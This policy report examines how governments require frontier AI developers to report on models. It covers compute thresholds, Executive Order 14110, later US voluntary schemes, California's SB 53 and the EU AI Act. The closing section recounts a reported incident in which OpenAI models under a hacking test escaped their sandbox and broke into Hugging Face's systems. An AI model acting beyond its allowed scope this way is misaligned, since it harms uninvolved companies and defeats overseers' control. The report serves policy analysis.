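A reporting duty needs a threshold, and many proposals have based it on the compute used to train a model. Toner and Fist argued that more compute generally brings more capability, that compute is fairly easy to measure, and that a high threshold spares small developers. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, when they can't yet test the model's capabilities. But Toner and Fist doubted that compute alone would work for long. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones, and developers might similarly find creative ways to count their compute to stay under the threshold.

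Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the duty to report should depend on the company rather than on a model's training compute. They pointed to OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which improved when given more compute to think about each question. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the training threshold then under discussion. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

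Progress in algorithms weakens a fixed threshold too. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes between about seven months and about two years. A threshold that catches only the most dangerous models today could therefore soon miss equally dangerous ones.

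Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such a company would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems, and again before any major decision likely to increase risk substantially. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model counts as new. The reports could also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing a new algorithm.

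Companies might try to avoid the duty by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admitted that they had no very good answer to the objection that a developer behind the frontier could build something dangerous while spending less, but they still thought the leading companies would need special oversight.

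They also discussed combining the two approaches, so that the rules would cover any company that either spent enough or trained a large enough model. This seems the better choice for reporting, because each test catches some developers that the other misses. A company-level duty can still include reporting the compute used for each training run. Such a duty also suits reports on automated research, much of which happens inside the company between training runs.

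### Would reporting lead to licences that protect large companies?

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might eventually require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. They reserved licensing for the most dangerous AI activities, and thought that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. They argued that licensing only the release might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before then and companies might use it internally.

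Critics of this approach worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out. Anderljung and colleagues added to the concern because some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply. In their summary for GovAI, they said the rules would probably affect only a handful of rich companies, because they expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

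Reporting does not by itself let officials refuse permission, but a reporting scheme can come close to licensing. Toner and Fist's register might make registration a condition of legally selling or using a model. They also hoped the body running it would be a "seed crystal" for greater regulatory capacity. If that body could refuse or delay registration, the register would work much like a licence. A law could prevent this by making registration automatic once the developer files its report.

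Better information can also protect against regulatory capture, since regulators who know much less than the industry have to rely on its advice. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted governments to hire their own experts. The choice of threshold also affects the risk of capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups, whereas a fixed compute threshold would reach more of them as computing became cheaper.

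Governments could abuse the reporting system too. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues warned that badly designed powers to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. They were not writing about reporting, but confidential reports would help a government use those powers in this way by showing it which competitors were close behind.

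## What did US Executive Order 14110 make developers report, and what do governments require now?

In July 2023, four GovAI researchers asked the White House to require reports on large training runs. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring such reports (Federal Register, 2023).

### A duty based on defence law

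Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. It also allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

The Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, missile launchers and security software. It said officials therefore needed to know which companies were developing powerful models, how reliable and secure those models were, and how an enemy might misuse them.

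Biden used an existing law, so he didn't have to wait for Congress. But any later president could revoke the order and end the reporting duty.

### Who had to report, and what

The order applied to companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. This meant a foundation model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to keep the government informed about:

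- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful abilities and weaknesses, and what the company had done in response.

The order required NIST to write guidance on red-team testing. Until NIST did, companies had to report any tests they had run for four dangers: helping people obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

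Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered cloud companies and other owners that trained no models themselves, so officials could have used the reports to look for large clusters that no developer had mentioned.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would cover the customer's identity and the training run. This part of the order relied on a different law, which covers economic powers in national emergencies.

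### The thresholds, with an example

The Commerce Department was to set the reporting thresholds and update them regularly. Until then, the order applied three interim ones:

- for most models, more than 10²⁶ operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, with the machines in one data centre and a network between them faster than 100 gigabits a second.

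Suppose a company installs 100,000 chips in one data centre with a fast enough network. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so together they reach 10²⁰. The company must report the cluster even if it never trains a model there.

Chips rarely run at their peak during training, partly because they have to wait for data. At 40% of peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a model trained on it would pass the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A model trained mainly on biological sequences would pass its lower threshold in about 42 minutes.

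The general threshold was high for 2023, at more than 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. It was also five times that of the imaginary model described earlier, so that model's developer would not have had to report anything about it.

### What the government received

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau later confirmed that it had collected the information the order called for. The Defense Production Act protects confidential business information, and the companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were candid or useful to officials.

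In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing the single survey with regular reports. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any model or cluster above the thresholds that it had worked on that quarter or planned to work on in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with no changes could just confirm that there were none. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters.

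The bureau kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini said a separate survey would cover biological models.

The rule never took effect. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists the proposal but no final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months, and the 2024 survey is the only collection the bureau is known to have completed.

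### How the order compared with the UK proposal

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to report at least a month before training and again at least a month before release. Biden's order covered planned training but set no such deadlines. Under the quarterly rule, officials' warning would have depended on how far ahead a company planned. If a company had decided by September to start training on 1 March, officials could have heard about it in the autumn, several months earlier than the UK proposal would have required. But if it had decided in January to start in February, the quarterly report would have arrived after training began. A company could also have waited until the end of the quarter to report an alarming test result.

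Executive Order 14110 and Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal both covered dangerous capabilities and the location of computers. The order also covered how developers secured training and who held the model weights, while Mulani and Whittlestone asked for more detail about the model and the chips used for it.

Unlike the voluntary British scheme, the order was compulsory, but it did not fully prevent companies from avoiding tests they would have to report. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report results only for tests it had chosen to run.

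### The federal government's voluntary approach in 2026

After the revocation, the federal government relied mainly on agreements with companies. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

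On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

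The threshold therefore depends on capability in a single field, and the public can't see where it is set. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking for the voluntary framework to be made public.

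Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan about regulating companies instead of models, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that the scheme was voluntary in name only and that the order was a de facto licensing system. Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI. As evidence of licensing, he wrote that the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

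The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, but treats this as a separate measure from the June order. Ball's examples are good evidence that the government could keep a model off the market, but weaker evidence that the order gave it that power. Either way, a developer that expects officials to block a release has a strong reason to offer them access. Ball wanted private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, to check whether companies followed their own safety plans.

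Auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

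The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to set up their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

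Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers sends their findings to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duty. It mentions the possibility of later laws or regulations.

Congress has not filled the gap. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set up frameworks for transparency and security testing of frontier models. Ball thought it very close to his own proposal. Other bills followed, but none had become law by early December.

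### Reporting duties in the states and the European Union

Compulsory reporting in the United States now comes from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the Biden order's figure of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

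Those summaries are the nearest American equivalent to routine reports on unreleased models, but the law does not require advance notice of training. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York gives companies 72 hours to report one, but its law does not take effect until January 2027. Trump has tried to limit such state rules. In a December 2025 order, he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

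The EU AI Act of 2024 has a lower threshold and an earlier deadline. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. The imaginary British model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be covered in Europe but not in California.

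Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

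### The July 2026 incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien date the attack to 11 July and call it the first publicly verified case of AI models acting on their own to compromise an uninvolved company's systems. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

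Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and notified other affected services. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones or when.

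An official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The state's attorney general announced an investigation.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical incident require actual harm, such as injury, death or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

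It was unclear whether OpenAI's models had deceived anyone or had only used every means available. KQED read the law as excluding all safety tests of this kind. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. They also thought a company may need to investigate an incident to find out whether the law applies, although reports are meant to give officials the facts they need to investigate.

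They also noted that a report under these laws need contain little more than the date and a short summary, so officials would not learn from it how secure the test environment was or how long OpenAI took to notice. They added that the laws focus on released models, while developers often use more capable ones internally with fewer safeguards. California's quarterly summaries partly address this, but they cover only assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena warned that requiring companies to report only the assessments they make rewards them for skipping assessments, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

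They recommended requiring developers to report unexpected events, dangerous new capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. They also recommended routine reports on unreleased models and powers for officials to investigate. They criticised state laws that stop officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets the state share reports with the federal government if it first considers trade secrets and security risks.

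OpenAI disclosed more than California required, but it controlled what outsiders could examine. It let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour over 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been.

Under Biden's order, the government would probably not have learned of the attack any sooner. The proposed quarterly rule would have made a report on July's events due after September, well after OpenAI's announcement. But if training the prototype had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, the Commerce Department could have learned that it existed and asked for its hacking test results before July. Trump's voluntary scheme is less suited to such a model. A developer can ask the NSA to assess a model still in development, but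 the 30 days of access come before release to trusted partners, and OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents, which SB 53 did not cover either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. By late August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described this as a reversal.
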